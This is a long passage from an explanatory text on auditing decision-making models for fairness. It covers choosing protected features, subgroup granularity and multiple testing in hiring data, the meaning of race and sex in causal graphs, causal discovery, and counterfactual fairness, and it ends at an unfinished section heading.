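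A majority judged half of the features unfair to use. Relevance was the most common reason, cited in 74% of the pilot responses, while reliability and whether the feature causes reoffending were each cited in more than 40%. A simple classifier could predict with over 85% accuracy whether a person would call a feature fair, based on how that person had rated it on the eight properties. The two properties concerned with discrimination made no statistically significant difference to the prediction.

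Participants often disagreed about whether a feature was fair to use, and Grgić-Hlača and colleagues trace most of this to disagreement about the features' properties, especially what causes what. People who agreed on the properties tended to reach the same moral judgement. When the people consulted about an audit disagree over a feature, it may help to settle factual questions first, such as whether living in a high-crime neighbourhood makes someone more likely to reoffend. The survey is weaker evidence about discrimination because none of its ten features was race or sex, so it cannot show that people care little about unequal treatment by either.

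Later surveys did ask about race. According to *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review that found six studies of input features, respondents considered race and political affiliation more unfair to use than age and health status. Neither the US nor the UK list for credit includes political opinion, so an auditor might take this finding as a reason to add it. Public opinion is a weaker reason to leave a feature unprotected, since an unpopular group may need protection precisely because most people see nothing wrong with penalising it.

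Fairness researchers have tended to choose features that are easy to study. *Software Fairness* (2022), a survey of the field, found that 79.5% of works examined age, gender or race, while religion and class each appeared in fewer than 2.5%. It attributes the popularity of the usual features to how easy they are to manipulate in standard datasets. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson et al., 2024) compared the features protected by law on several continents with those used in 280 experiments from 142 publications. It also found that researchers preferred the features that were easiest to get and hardly used some that are legally protected.

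Both surveys describe older research, but an auditor who copies the groups from a well-known paper may still be copying whichever groups an old dataset happened to record. Even the largest recent study of hiring algorithms, published in 2026, could compare applicants only by race and sex because its data did not include age or disability.

### How finely to divide people

Once a feature is in the protected set, the auditor has to decide how to group people by it. A broad age band can hide a disadvantage to a narrower group within it, as the example of applicants aged 20 to 25 showed. Regoli and colleagues list several ways to draw the bands: one for each year of age, a few broad classes (such as under 30, 30 to 60 and over 60), bands with equal numbers of applicants, or divisions people already use in everyday life. They do not recommend one. A sensible default is to start with any age the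 law uses, such as 40 in US employment law, and add narrower bands where they contain enough applicants to analyze.

The same problem affects other features. "Disabled" covers both deaf people and people with chronic pain, and a model could treat the two very differently. Someone with parents of different races may fit several ethnic categories or none.

Combining features multiplies the number of groups. Nine yes-or-no features make 2⁹ = 512 combinations, so 10,000 records leave an average of about 20 people in each. If every applicant has a 60% chance of approval, whatever their group, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to 30 percentage points between the approval rates of two groups of 20. If the auditor instead uses one feature that splits the records in half, each group has 5,000 people and the gap from chance is usually no more than about 2 points.

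A useful middle course is to check pairs of features, such as race and sex. This loses little statistical precision if none of the groups is rare. Nine features make 36 pairs, and each pair divides people into four groups. If every feature splits the records evenly, each group has about 2,500 people, and gaps due to chance stay under about 3 points. But if 5% of applicants have one feature and 5% have another, and the two are unrelated, only about 25 of the 10,000 will have both.

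### What finer grouping found in hiring

Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reported on a Stanford-led study of a hiring tool that looked fair until researchers divided the data more finely. The study, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), examined about 4.2 million job applications that the company pymetrics screened between 2018 and 2022. Applicants to 1,746 positions at 156 employers played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and planning, and a model for each position recommended them or didn't. Employers usually rejected applicants the model did not recommend.

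Bommasani and colleagues applied the four-fifths rule from US employment guidelines. Under this rule, a group suffers "adverse impact" if its impact ratio (its selection rate divided by the highest group's) is below 0.8 and the difference in selection rates is statistically significant. With all positions pooled, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest, so the pooled results pass. An earlier study by pymetrics researchers also pooled the data and found no problem.

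The results changed when Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately. About 11% of positions had adverse impact against Black applicants, and these positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5% and 15%. If the models had recommended both groups at the rate of the most selected group, about 41,000 more applications from Black and Asian applicants would have gone forward. Bana explained to Dunham that a model might favour a group for warehouse jobs and disfavour it for finance jobs, and the average would look balanced.

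Grouping positions by occupation still hid nearly all of this. In computing and mathematical jobs, the average ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold, although one in six positions had adverse impact against them.

Dividing applicants by sex as well as race added less. Bommasani and colleagues describe the disparities as similar for men and women of the same race. Fewer positions had adverse impact against Black women (56) or Black men (71) than against Black applicants as a whole (82). But 44% of Black women's applications and 35% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact against them. Part of that increase may come from the method, which compares each group with the group that has the highest selection rate. That highest rate tends to rise as the number of groups grows.

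The important division in this case was by job, which is not a feature of the applicants. An auditor who added five more protected features but still pooled the positions could have missed the problem. New York's guidance on Local Law 144 may encourage the mistake of pooling positions, because its worked example appears to merge data from different positions and employers. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure adverse impact for each position.

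### The cost of a long list

Every extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. If a model treats everyone alike and an auditor tests 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%, assuming the tests are independent. With 512 groups, the auditor should expect about 26 false alarms.

Statisticians have ways to correct for this. Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that an auditor flags. The auditor ranks the *m* tests by p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if chance alone were at work. The auditor then finds the highest rank *k* for which

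p-value at rank *k* ≤ (*k* ÷ *m*) × 0.05

and flags every result up to that rank. With 100 tests, for example, a p-value of 0.005 is low enough at rank 10, but a result that ranks first with the same p-value does not meet its own limit of 0.0005. The correction made a large difference in the hiring data:

| Group | Positions tested | Flagged before correction | Flagged after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
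| Black | 772 | 136 | 82 |
| Asian | 883 | 75 | 47 |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 | 6 |
| White | 877 | 17 | 4 |

Correcting for multiple tests removed 40 of the 46 flags for Hispanic applicants. Some of those 40 may have been real, since a stricter test also misses more true gaps. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected results may matter just as much to an enforcement agency. Protecting more groups makes this trade-off worse, because each added group makes the test stricter for all the others.

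Long lists also give the auditor more discretion. An auditor who can choose among nine features, several sets of age bands and hundreds of combinations can probably find one grouping under which the model passes and another under which it fails. Regoli and colleagues warn of "fairwashing", in which an organisation picks a simple check that makes its system look fair. A hostile auditor could instead pick a check that makes the system look unfair.

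These are good reasons to limit the list of features on which a model passes or fails, but weaker reasons not to examine other features. The wealth gap that Roy and Papadopoulos found by looking beyond sex was far too large to be due to chance. The auditor can keep two lists. The first, which decides whether the model passes, contains the legally protected features and a few additions, with the age bands and combinations fixed in writing before anyone sees the results. The second can be as long as the auditor likes and may include groups found by clustering software. A gap on the second list counts against the model only if it appears again in fresh data.

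## Drawing the causal graph: what the variables mean and how far to trust the arrows

After choosing the protected features, the auditor can use a causal graph to record how they relate to everything else in the data. But an arrow from race to income is only as clear as the definition of race. Statisticians, philosophers and lawyers disagree about what "race" or "sex" means in such a graph, and some deny that either belongs there. The auditor needs to settle this before drawing any arrows, because the meaning of the variable determines how many features count as its effects.

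### What an arrow out of "sex" claims

An arrow from one variable to another claims that if someone changed the first and left everything else alone, the second would tend to change. Researchers call the imagined change an intervention and write it do(X = x), meaning "set X to the value x". If X moves from x₀ to x₁, its total effect on the chance of admission to a university is

total effect = P(admitted | do(X = x₁)) − P(admitted | do(X = x₀))

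The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Within departments, though, women did about as well as men, and sometimes slightly better. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to departments with few places per applicant. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) reproduces the computer scientist Judea Pearl's graph of this case. One arrow runs straight from sex to admission, and Pearl reads this direct effect as intentional discrimination. An indirect effect runs from sex to choice of department and then to admission.

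Both paths start at "sex", so both assume that it makes sense to imagine changing an applicant's sex. The statistician Paul Holland objected in 1986 with the maxim "no causation without manipulation". A doctor can give a patient a drug or withhold it, but nobody can assign an applicant's sex. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) explains that race and gender can't be causes under Holland's principle. Pearl replies that a hypothetical intervention is enough, since the moon causes the tides even though nobody can move it.

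Pearl is right that practical impossibility can't be the whole problem. No ethics board would let researchers force people to smoke, but Weinberger (2023) points out in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* that it is clear enough what the experiment would look like. With race it is much less clear. If a scientist could somehow alter a fetus's genes to change the future child's race, the whole life would go differently, and the adult might never apply for the job in question. Other experiments would change an adult's appearance, or only what an employer believes about the adult. Each would have its own result, so "the effect of race" has no definite size until someone specifies the change.

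### Choosing what to change

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, treat the decision-maker's perception of a trait as the cause. An experimenter can't change a defendant's race but can change what a prosecutor believes about it. Perception also happens at a specific time. Greiner's blog post *Timing Is Everything* puts the natural starting point at the moment when the decision-maker first perceives the trait. The researcher may hold fixed whatever happened to the defendant before then, and only what comes later can be an effect.

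Treating the race variable as perceived race fits the best-known experiment on hiring discrimination, which *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) recounts. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Presumably the names changed what employers believed about the applicants' race.

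But perceived race cannot replace "race" in every causal graph. Weinberger considers a model in which race affects hiring both directly and through qualifications, because earlier discrimination kept some applicants from getting a good education. If the auditor replaces "race" with "race as this employer perceives it", the arrow to qualifications no longer makes sense, because today's employer had nothing to do with that earlier discrimination.

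The epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson took a different approach in 2014. They ask how much of a gap between racial groups would remain if some other factor, such as income, had the same distribution in both groups. Nobody's race has to change, only their income. Suppose a lender's loan officers approve these shares of applicants:

| | High income | Low income | Share with a high income |
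|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 80% | 40% | 75% |
| Black applicants | 70% | 30% | 25% |

The lender approves 70% of white applicants overall (0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 40) and 40% of Black applicants (0.25 × 70 + 0.75 × 30), a gap of 30 points. If Black applicants had the same incomes as white applicants, the lender would approve 60% of them (0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 30). Equal incomes would remove 20 of the 30 points and leave 10.

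This calculation is useful to an auditor, but it depends on income actually causing approvals. If savings drive both income and approval but are missing from the lender's data, raising incomes alone might not close 20 points of the gap. The remaining 10 points could come from discrimination or from any other difference between the groups.

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, break race into elements such as name, skin colour, dialect and neighbourhood. A researcher may be able to vary one of these even though nobody can vary race as a whole. One way is to show people a racial cue, such as a name. Another is to compare people within a racial group, such as those with lighter and darker skin.

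Treating race as a bundle of elements makes experiments possible, but someone still has to decide which elements belong in the bundle and whether an effect of one element is an effect of race. An employer who rejects Jamal and calls Greg, for example, has responded to a name, and the experiment matters only because the employer infers something about race from the name.

### When a feature is part of the category

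The strongest critics of these graphs are constructivists, who hold that social practices make race and sex what they are. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that it is wrong to look for discrimination by measuring a "treatment effect of race" on otherwise identical people. On this view, the main mistake is to assume that race could vary while everything around it stayed the same, and the difficulty of changing someone's race is secondary.

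Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use religion to illustrate a constitutive relation, in which one thing helps to make another what it is. Believing in the resurrection of Christ is part of what it is to be Catholic, much as two hydrogen atoms are part of what makes a molecule water, rather than a cause of the water. An arrow from "Catholic" to "believes in the resurrection of Christ" would misrepresent this relation, because an arrow joins two things that exist independently, with the cause coming first.

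A causal graph must also be modular, meaning that one part of the system can change while the rest works as before. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine every Catholic giving up Sunday Mass for Saturday services at a temple. A modular graph would treat "Catholic" as the same category with the same remaining effects, which seems absurd. They make the same argument about Berkeley. Part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society, they argue, is that people associate mathematics with men. On this view, a question about how the university would treat women if both sexes applied to mathematics equally often is about a society in which "woman" means something else.

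Their other argument starts from what makes discrimination wrong. Rejecting applicants for having attached earlobes is irrational and unkind. Rejecting women is wrong in a further way, because many other people and institutions also treat women worse. If "sex" in the graph meant only a bodily trait, its direct effect on admission would be no more troubling than the effect of earlobes. So the direct effect is worth measuring because of social facts that the graph shows as separate effects of sex.

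In a related argument from 2021, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart warned that fairness tests based on imagining the same person with a different race or gender can depend on an incoherent idea of what these categories are.

In a causal graph, two features that define each other should not have an arrow between them. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) makes this point about features that define each other at the same moment, because neither can come first. An auditor who protects religion should treat attendance at Mass as part of the variable "Catholic" rather than as an effect of it.

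### What survives the objection

Weinberger accepts that race may be socially constructed but denies that this makes it identical to the signs people use to recognise it. In the résumé experiment, the name is a signal of race, so researchers can change the name and learn how employers respond to race without changing anyone's race. Mossé and colleagues doubt that this answers the constructivists. They argue that, to keep the graph modular, Weinberger would have to treat schools, neighbourhoods and social standing as signals of race too, which would leave race itself consisting of little more than looks and ancestry.

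Mossé and colleagues propose describing race at a different level from its parts. A bird trained to peck at red things will peck at a crimson card. It pecks because the card is red, and also because the card is crimson. Redness is a cause even though nobody can change the card from red to blue without changing its shade. In their account, race is like red, and names, ancestry and schooling are like the shades. The auditor should put race and its parts in separate graphs and state which combinations of parts count as which race.

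This works only if different ways of changing the parts have roughly the same effect. Changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a résumé may not have the same effect as changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university. An auditor can check this by making each change separately. If changing the name moves a hiring score by 1 point and changing the university moves it by 15, a single figure for "the effect of race" would hide that difference.

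The constructivist objection applies less to an audit than to research on society. To test whether a model depends on sex, the auditor changes the entry for sex in one file and runs the model again, which does not alter what it means to be a woman. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann themselves accept that one can tell a decision-maker about a Catholic who never goes to Mass and watch what happens, but they object to drawing conclusions about the category from such cases. The "must not depend" test is therefore still valid, provided the auditor reports only how the model responds to that entry when the rest of the file stays the same.

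The objection does defeat the idea that a graph can separate discrimination from everything else without a moral judgement. Mossé and colleagues illustrate this with *Bostock*, a 2020 US Supreme Court case in which an employer had fired a gay man. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired, and found none. Both sides changed the employee's sex, but the majority held "attracted to men" fixed, while the dissenters held "attracted to the same sex" fixed. They could not determine by causal analysis alone which to hold fixed.

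Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, shows that researchers face the same choice even in a well-run experiment. They can estimate the all-else-equal effect, which holds other traits the same across races, or the within-race effect, which lets those traits differ as they do in society. For a prosecutor's decision, the all-else-equal effect compares a Black and a white suspect who were both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The within-race effect might compare a Black suspect from Brownsville with a white suspect from the rich and largely white Upper East Side. In the loan example, the all-else-equal effect of race is 10 points and the within-race effect is 30.

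Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on whether Hispanic voters prefer Hispanic candidates. The all-else-equal effect was indistinguishable from zero, while the within-race effect was clearly positive. Both estimates came from the same data, so reporting only one would have given a misleadingly simple answer.

Leavitt's approach keeps both camps' main insights, and an auditor can use it without first settling what race is. But it requires a way to identify a group's members without relying on the traits that go with membership. For race, Leavitt uses descent, real or presumed, so a white suspect in Brownsville is unusual but still white. This is harder with religion, where belief and practice may be part of what makes someone a member.

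### How the meaning sets the number of effects

Suppose a loan officer interviews applicants, writes notes, and enters everything into a scoring model. Which features count as effects of race depends on when the influence of "race" begins. The table gives three possible readings, assuming that employers, landlords, and schools sometimes discriminate.

| Feature | Race as the loan officer perceives it | Race as others have perceived it since the first job | Race as a social position held since birth |
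|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer's notes | yes | yes | yes |
| Income | no | yes | yes |
| Postcode | no | yes | yes |
| School qualifications | no | no | yes |
| Date of birth | no | no | no |

The number of effects race has in the table depends on what "race" means. If it means the loan officer's perception, there is only one, because the applicant's schooling and income came before the interview. If it means a position in society held since birth, there are four, and in a real file nearly every feature could be an effect. Likewise, the disputed arrow from sex to employment disappears if "sex" means only what the loan officer perceives, but is hard to deny if it means a position in society.

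If an audit extends protection to descendants, the choice of meaning could increase the number of extra protected features from one to dozens. It also gives an organisation an easy way to shrink the audit. If a model scores online applications with no name, photograph or race column, nobody perceives the applicant's race. A race variable that means perceived race then has no effects in the graph, so postcode and income aren't protected as its descendants, however closely they correlate with race.

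The choice should therefore follow from the question the audit has to answer. Perceived race suits a complaint that a particular official treated someone worse because of race. It is too narrow for an auditor who wants to know whether a model passes on disadvantages from school or work, and the applicant's racial group is a better variable for that purpose. An audit that asks both questions can use both variables. Labeling the perception variable "race as perceived at interview" instead of "race" on the graph prevents much confusion later.

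### Drawing the arrows from expert knowledge

Auditors usually draw the arrows by asking people who know the field. For each pair of features, they ask whether one could influence the other, and whether something else could influence both. Timing settles many cases, because a loan decision can't influence last year's income and nothing in the file can influence a date of birth.

Other cases remain unsettled even among informed people. Regoli and colleagues give the example of religion and education. Someone's religion may shape their schooling, but schooling may also change what they believe. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) uses an example in which more education can lead to a loss of faith, so the arrow runs from education to religion. An auditor who protects religion would get a different list of its descendants depending on which way the arrow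 runs.

The direction of the arrow also changes the total effect. Suppose the figures from the loan example stay the same, but the two groups are religions and "has a degree" replaces "high income". If religion influences who gets a degree, the degree is a mediator, and the total effect of religion is the whole 30-point gap. If having a degree influences religion, the degree is a common cause of religion and approval, so the auditor has to compare people with the same education, and the total effect is only 10 points.

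The direct effect is 10 points in both graphs, so an auditor can leave this argument to the experts unless they want the total effect. It helps to check which arrows the audit's conclusion depends on before spending weeks on the others.

### Learning the arrows from data

Causal discovery algorithms try to work out the graph from the data. Three common ones work as follows:

- **PC**, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, starts with a line between every pair of variables. It removes a line if the two variables are unrelated among people who are alike in other respects. For example, if first language tells you nothing about the interview decision once you know the test score, PC removes the line between language and decision.
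- **GES** (greedy equivalence search) gives each possible graph a score for how well it fits the data, with a penalty for complexity. It adds and removes arrows until the score stops improving.
- **FCI** (fast causal inference) works like PC but allows for common causes that nobody recorded. It is more cautious as a result, and often leaves the direction of an arrow open.

Data can sometimes show which way an arrow points. If talent and training are unrelated in general but related among people with the same test score, both probably influence the score. But often several graphs fit the data equally well. In *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023) generated 100,000 records from a graph with seven arrows and ran causal discovery algorithms on them. PC, GES and FCI all found the direction of four arrows and left three undirected. More records would not have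 helped, because a graph with some of those three arrows reversed can produce exactly the same data.

The algorithms also disagree with each other on real data. *Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) ran PC, GES and FCI on the Adult census data and looked for paths to income from race, sex, age and marital status. PC found a direct arrow from sex to income, along with several indirect paths through marital status, family relationship, type of employer and hours worked. GES produced a much sparser graph that kept the direct arrow from sex but had no directed path from race to income. FCI found a fully directed path only from marital status and left race, sex and age unresolved.

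No path from any of the four features to income was fully directed in all three graphs. An auditor who had run only GES might have reported that race does not affect income, a conclusion Zanna and colleagues warn against. A missing path means that this algorithm found none among these variables, and the Adult data contain nothing about inherited wealth, discrimination at work or unequal access to good schools.

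The same algorithm can also give different answers. Binkytė and colleagues had also studied the Adult data, using seven variables and some information about their order in time. Neither PC nor GES produced a direct arrow from sex to income. The two studies differed in their variables and settings, which was apparently enough to remove the arrow that many auditors would care about most.

Binkytė and colleagues found that the direction of a single arrow could reverse a finding of discrimination. Using the COMPAS records, they measured how far race affected reoffending through age and sex, which they considered unacceptable channels. The PC algorithm left the line between race and age without a direction. If the arrow ran from race to age, the measure was 0.096, which they read as discrimination against non-white defendants. If it ran from age to race, the measure was −0.064, which they read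 as discrimination in favour of non-white defendants.

That result is a good warning, but neither arrow between race and age is believable, since a person's race and age don't affect each other. The two are more likely to be correlated because the people arrested in each racial group have different age profiles. A person drawing the graph by hand would have quickly ruled out both arrows.

There is some evidence that this kind of common sense helps. Cohausz, Kappenberger and Stuckenschmidt (2025), in *Causal Graphs and Fairness in Machine Learning*, adapted discovery algorithms to use the kind of background knowledge auditors normally have. The learned graphs became more accurate, which improved the fairness assessments based on them.

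An algorithm is most useful as a check on a graph people have already drawn. If it finds a link the experts left out, they should look for an explanation. If it omits an arrow they have good reason to believe in, such as one from sex to hours worked, the auditor should keep the arrow and note the disagreement.

### Recording the doubt on a Causal Card

Doubts about a graph tend to disappear on the way from the analyst to the manager who reads the summary. Zanna and colleagues propose a Causal Card to keep them attached to the result. It has six fields, which the auditor of a lender might fill in like this:

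| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision and claim | Personal loans; "sex affects approval through hours worked" |
| Causal graphs considered | One drawn with two labour economists, one learned with FCI |
| Assumptions and omissions | No data on childcare or on past discrimination at work |
| Stability | The path is in the drawn graph; FCI leaves its direction open |
| Status of the claim | Assumption-sensitive |
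| Response | Compare approval rates by sex, with and without adjusting for hours |

Each claim drawn from the graph has its own status, because the same graph may support one arrow well and another badly. The status can be stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved. For the Adult data, Zanna and colleagues rate the claim about paths from protected features to income as "assumption-sensitive / unresolved". They conclude that no single algorithm's graph could justify a firm statement either way.

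The card takes little work to make and gives critics something specific to dispute. But it includes no test of which graphs are plausible enough to list, so an organisation could add implausible ones to make an unwelcome finding look uncertain. Zanna and colleagues recognise that people may exaggerate uncertainty to justify delay. They haven't tested whether reading a card improves decisions. An auditor can guard against padding by justifying every graph on the card and not treating "unresolved" as a pass.

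### Reporting a range

An auditor who can't settle on one estimate may still be able to rule out most values. In the example of religion and degrees, the total effect is either 10 or 30 points, depending on one arrow. The auditor can honestly report a range of 10 to 30 points, which excludes zero.

Partial identification does something similar for causes that nobody recorded. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) start with FCI and use background knowledge to remove graphs that make no sense. For each remaining graph, a program tries many possible hidden causes and ways they might act, and keeps those that could have produced the data. Each one implies a size for the effect, and the auditor reports the middle 95% of these sizes as a range.

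They applied this to COMPAS scores, counting anything above 5 out of 10 as high. Some of the ranges were very wide:

| Feature | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race (African-American or not) | 0 | 0 | 23 to 28 points |
| Age (over or under 30) | 3 to 45 points | −11 to −4 points | −26 to 32 points |
| Sex | 0 | −2 to 17 points | −13 to 15 points |

A spurious effect is the part of a gap that comes from common causes, such as the neighbourhood where someone grew up. The direct effect for age is how much more likely people over 30 would be to get a high score if COMPAS treated them as under 30. It is probably positive, but could be small or very large. The data don't settle whether the spurious effect of age is positive or negative.

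The row for race looks far more precise because of how the graph was drawn. Rho and colleagues used a single graph for race, and it had no path from race to the score, so the two zeros follow from the graph and were not measured. Without that path, the spurious effect equals the raw gap between the groups, which was 25 points. The range of 23 to 28 therefore reflects little more than the uncertainty in estimating that gap.

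On this graph, COMPAS meets a fairness standard that forbids race from influencing the score. A different graph could easily change that. Rho and colleagues introduce their method with an example that has an arrow from race to prior criminal record, because a biased judge may punish the same act more harshly. Adding that arrow to the COMPAS graph, along with one from prior record to the score, would give race an indirect effect on the score. Their method can combine the results from several graphs, and an auditor should use it that way whenever experts disagree about an arrow. The resulting range will usually be wider, but it will account for the most important disagreement.

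## Extending protection to what a protected feature influences

An auditor who has drawn a causal graph still has to decide which of the features influenced by a protected feature to protect as well. For example, if sex influences work experience and a model rewards experience, the auditor could protect sex alone or protect both.

Suppose an employer ranks applicants with this formula:

score = 10 × years of experience + 50 (if the degree is technical) + test score

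In the auditor's graph, arrows run from sex to experience and from sex to type of degree, but none runs from sex to the test. Being a woman lowers average experience by 1.5 years, through career gaps. It also lowers the share of people with technical degrees by 0.2, say from 50% to 30%. The total effect on the average score is

10 × (−1.5) + 50 × (−0.2) + 0 = −25 points

The model passes the "must not depend" test if the auditor protects only sex, because sex is not one of its inputs, but it fails if the auditor also protects everything that sex influences.

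### Protecting every descendant

Cooper and Bousdira call the wider rule fairness through causal independence. A classifier κ satisfies it if someone can write its decisions as

κ = f(variables that nobody can reach from a protected feature by following the arrows)

Every descendant of a protected feature is then also protected. In the employer's formula, this rules out experience and the degree and leaves only the test.

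Applying the rule sometimes takes more than reading the list of inputs. The eligibility rule for the training course mentions maternity leave, a descendant of sex, but in practice it means "people without jobs", so it passes as long as the graph has no arrow from sex to employment.

The auditor only needs to know which arrows exist, not how strong they are. That makes the rule easy to check, but a trivial influence counts as much as a large one. If being a woman lowered average experience by one week, a difference worth about 0.2 points, the employer would still have to stop using experience.

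### Counterfactual fairness

Cooper and Bousdira adapted their rule from a definition by Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A decision is counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group, with everything that group membership influences changed to match. In symbols,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

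for every possible result y and every other group a′. Here Ŷ is the model's output, A is the protected feature, X is the rest of the file, and U stands for background factors that nothing in the graph influences. The notation A←a′ means "set A to a′ and let its descendants change". Both sides concern the same person, whose actual file shows X = x and A = a.

Take a woman with six years of experience, no technical degree and a test score of 70. Her score is 130. The calculation has three steps:

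1. Use her file to estimate her background factors, such as her interest in technical subjects.
2. Change her sex in the graph and keep the background factors as they are.
3. Work out what her experience, degree and test score would then have been, and run the model again.

If career gaps reduce every woman's experience by 1.5 years, she would have had 7.5 years of experience as a man. Whether she would also have had a technical degree is less certain. Of every 100 women, 70 have no technical degree, and 20 of those would have had one as men, assuming that no woman with a technical degree would have lacked one as a man. So there is a 29% chance that her score would have been 195 and a 71% chance that it would have been 145. Both differ from her actual score of 130, so the model is not counterfactually fair to her.

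This test differs from changing the entry for sex in her file and rerunning the model, which would leave her score at 130.

Kusner and colleagues prove that any model that uses only non-descendants of the protected feature is counterfactually fair, since none of its inputs change in the third step. But a model that uses descendants can also be counterfactually fair if their effects cancel out, which is a weakness of the definition. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, describe a company where women do their jobs better than men on average, while a biased executive pays men more for the same performance. If the two effects are equally large, each woman earns what she would have earned as a man, so the salaries are counterfactually fair even though the executive is plainly discriminating. Cooper and Bousdira's rule would catch this, because the salaries depend on sex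 and on performance, which is a descendant of sex.

### The law-school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tried their definition on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They aimed to predict students' first-year average grades from their college grades and law-school entrance exam scores, without letting race or sex influence the prediction.

They believed that race and sex influenced both the college grades and the exam score, so no recorded feature was safe to use. They built two models to address this. "Fair K" assumes a hidden variable, knowledge, that raises all the grades and scores and is unrelated to race or sex. It estimates each student's knowledge and predicts from that alone. "Fair Add" predicts college grades and exam scores from race and sex, then uses only the differences between the actual and predicted values. If students of a certain race and sex average 3.2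 in college and one of them has 3.5, the model uses the 0.3 difference.

| Model | What it uses | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | college grades, exam score, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | college grades, exam score | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | what race and sex don't explain in the grades and exam score | 0.918 |
| Fair K | estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

Fair Add's root-mean-square error, roughly the size of a typical prediction error, is about 5% larger than the full model's, and Fair K's is about 6% larger. These figures may overstate the loss of accuracy, since Kusner and colleagues think race and sex also bias the first-year grades they used to measure the error.

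The loss in accuracy looks small, but the result depends on the assumption that average knowledge is the same in every group. If bad schools taught some students less, Fair K treats a real gap in knowledge as an error in the grades. That may be the right way to compensate those students, but it is a moral choice that the data can't confirm.

Plečko and Bareinboim construct two models of the company with the same causal graph and the same observable data. In one, a woman who performs better than most women would also have performed better than most men if she had been a man. In the other, she would have performed worse than most men. Only one of the models makes the salaries counterfactually fair, and no amount of data can tell them apart, because nobody appears in the data as both a man and a woman.

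Kusner and colleagues accept that such assumptions are generally unfalsifiable and describe them as provisional conjectures. Designers can perhaps work with a conjecture if they state it, but an auditor needs stronger support to fail someone else's model. A rule that relies only on the graph at least avoids this problem.

### Correcting a feature instead of banning it

Fair Add keeps information that a ban on descendants would throw away, but it requires each student's race and sex. Kusner and colleagues explain why with a hypothetical car insurer. Aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. People of one race also like red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars without looking at race therefore overcharges people of that race. If the insurer includes race in a simple linear model, the model subtracts the part of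 the preference that comes from race, and the overcharge disappears.

The employer could similarly add 15 points to every woman's score to make up for career gaps, but the score would then depend directly on sex. A man who lost a job by ten points could obviously complain of direct discrimination, and the model would fail the test it passed when the auditor protected only sex. So in many real cases the employer can't use this correction, and has to either use experience as it stands or drop it.

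### Too strict and too lenient

Protecting all descendants often leaves a model with almost no features to use. Kusner and colleagues warn that many problems will have "few, if any" recorded features that are not descendants of a protected one, and the law-school data had none. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) explains that features such as age, sex and ethnicity usually stand at the start of a causal graph and influence many others. *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, also notes that most features are often descendants of the sensitive ones. In the loan file discussed earlier, if "race" means a social position held since birth, the lender could use only the applicant's date of birth.

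The rule is also too lenient, because it ignores features that merely share a common cause with the protected one. In the earlier religion example, country of birth influences both religion and first language, so the rule ignores first language. An employer could reject everyone with a certain first language, including nearly every applicant of one faith, and still satisfy the rule.

Kusner and colleagues reply that the auditor would have chosen the wrong protected features. In their view, an auditor should normally protect the causes of a protected feature too, such as the mother's race when race is protected. In the religion example, the auditor would add country of birth. But first language and the written test are both descendants of country of birth, so the employer could no longer use either, and the rule would be too strict again.

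Plečko and Bareinboim add that the common cause is often missing from the data. In the COMPAS records, race is correlated with age and sex, and nothing in the data explains why. They also mention China's one-child policy, which applied mainly in cities and shifted the balance of births there towards boys. As a result, sex and place of residence are correlated although neither influences the other, and an auditor can't protect the policy itself because it isn't a feature in the data.

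### Resolving variables

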